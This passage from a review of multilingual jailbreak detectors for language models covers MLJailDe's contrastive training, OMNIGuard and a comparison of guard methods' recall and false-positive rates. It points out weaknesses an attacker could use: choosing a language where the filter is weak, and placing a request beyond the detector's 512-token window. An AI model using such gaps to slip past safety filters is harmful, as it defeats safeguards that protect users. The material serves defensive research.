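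Alibaba still released the version without reinforcement learning because it gives its verdict first, and waiting for an explanation takes too long in live use. A developer would have to decide whether a gain of three F1 points justifies the delay.

### Representations that ignore language

In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to make jailbreak detection independent of language. They argue that a model trained on English puts jailbreak prompts from each language into a separate cluster, so a boundary learned for one language does not apply to another. Their detector, MLJailDe, learns to group jailbreak prompts from all languages together and keep them apart from harmless prompts.

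For training data, the researchers took 540 English prompts from Piet and colleagues' JailbreaksOverTime and had a language model translate each one three times into ten low-resource languages. They translated the results back into English and discarded any that had changed meaning. They also kept a translated jailbreak prompt only if it still drew a harmful response, and a translated harmless prompt only if it still got a similar answer. This left 1,239 jailbreak prompts and 2,232 harmless ones.

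A small text model then turns each prompt into an embedding, and training adjusts the distances between them. For prompt i, let P(i) be the other prompts in the batch with the same label, and let s_ij be the cosine similarity between prompts i and j. The loss for prompt i is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ip}/T)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(s_{ij}/T)}$$

where T, set to 0.1, controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. Suppose that a Swahili jailbreak prompt has a similarity of 0.8 to an English jailbreak prompt and 0.6 to a harmless Swahili prompt, with nothing else in the batch. The fraction is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶) ≈ 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If training lowers the similarity to the harmless prompt to 0.3, the fraction rises to 0.993 and the loss falls to 0.007. Language does not appear in the formula. It stops mattering only because prompts with the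 same label come in many languages.

An ordinary classification loss trains the verdict at the same time. The test set contains 60 new English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and their translations into the ten languages. People checked every translation the software produced to ensure native-quality wording.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.972 | 0.106 | 0.191 |
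| Plain translations | 0.950 | 0.985 | 0.967 |
| Checked translations | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.985 |

Translated training data makes a large difference, but the benefit of checking the translations is less certain. Five runs with checked translations gave F1 scores from 0.966 to 0.985, with an average of 0.973. The 0.985 in the table is the best of these runs, and the result for plain translations falls within the same range.

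The special loss may not add much either. Ordinary training of the same text model on the same checked translations gave an F1 of 0.968. In a separate comparison, leaving the loss out lowered F1 to 0.943. Measured against the five-run average, the loss could therefore improve F1 by between half a point and three points.

Saying that MLJailDe learns "intent" also overstates what it does, because its loss has only two labels and so pulls together all jailbreak prompts, whatever they ask for. When Jiang and colleagues instead pulled together only translations of the same prompt, which is closer to learning its intent, the detector produced many more false alarms.

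MLJailDe also did well in languages missing from its training data. In tests that left one language out of training at a time, its average F1 on the omitted language was 0.971. It did worst on Burmese, where it detected 25 of 30 jailbreak prompts.

These tests probably contain few unfamiliar attacks. Most of the jailbreak prompts in JailbreaksOverTime come from 76 templates, and Jiang and colleagues split their sample at random. Many test prompts therefore probably share a template with a training prompt. The results are good evidence that a detector can recognise a known template in a new language. The codebook filter could also do this, but it failed on unfamiliar content.

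The detector reads at most 512 tokens, but the prompts in its speed test averaged 1,526. It may therefore have classified most of them by their opening, which could be enough to recognize a familiar template but not to detect a request that comes later.

A guard can also use representations that the target model already has. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes OMNIGuard, which looks for the layer of a language model where representations of translations of the same sentence are most alike. OMNIGuard then averages that layer's activations over the prompt and trains a probe on the result.

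### How the methods compare

The published results come from different prompts, so readers cannot use the table to rank the methods. The mixed-language column gives Zhao and colleagues' F1 scores on CSRT.

| Method | Languages | Test prompts | Recall | FPR | Mixed-language test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then classify | 17 | Toxic comments | AUROC only | AUROC only | None found |
| Codebook | 4 | Standard templates | 78.5–91.9% | 1% | None found |
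| Codebook | 4 | Aegis 2.0 | 3.3–6.4% | 1% | None found |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 17 | Safety prompts, English / Tamil | 93% / 70% | 34% / 32% | 81 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 119 | MultiJail | about 63% | No harmless prompts | 56 |
| HaloGuard (0.8B) | 46 | Seven general test sets | 90.5% | 4.3% | None found |
| MLJailDe | 11 | Translated jailbreak prompts | 97% | about 2% | None found |

MLJailDe is the fastest method with a published time, at 38 prompts per second on two graphics processors. GPT-5, when asked only to answer "safe" or "unsafe", took about 14 seconds per prompt. It caught 99.7 percent of the same jailbreak prompts without any special training, but it also blocked about 9 percent of the harmless ones. The codebook needs only one embedding and a quick search, so it should be fast too. Translating with a language model first adds a delay that grows with the prompt's length, because the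 model has to write out the whole prompt again.

No published study appears to test any method in the table against an attacker who adapts to it in several languages. HaloGuard's developers attack their own guard continuously, but they use the results to produce new training data. Adaptive attacks in English have broken filters that did well on fixed prompts, and an attacker who can also choose the language has more ways to succeed. Such an attacker needs only one language in which the filter is weak, so a guard's lowest recall among the languages the target model understands matters more than its average recall.
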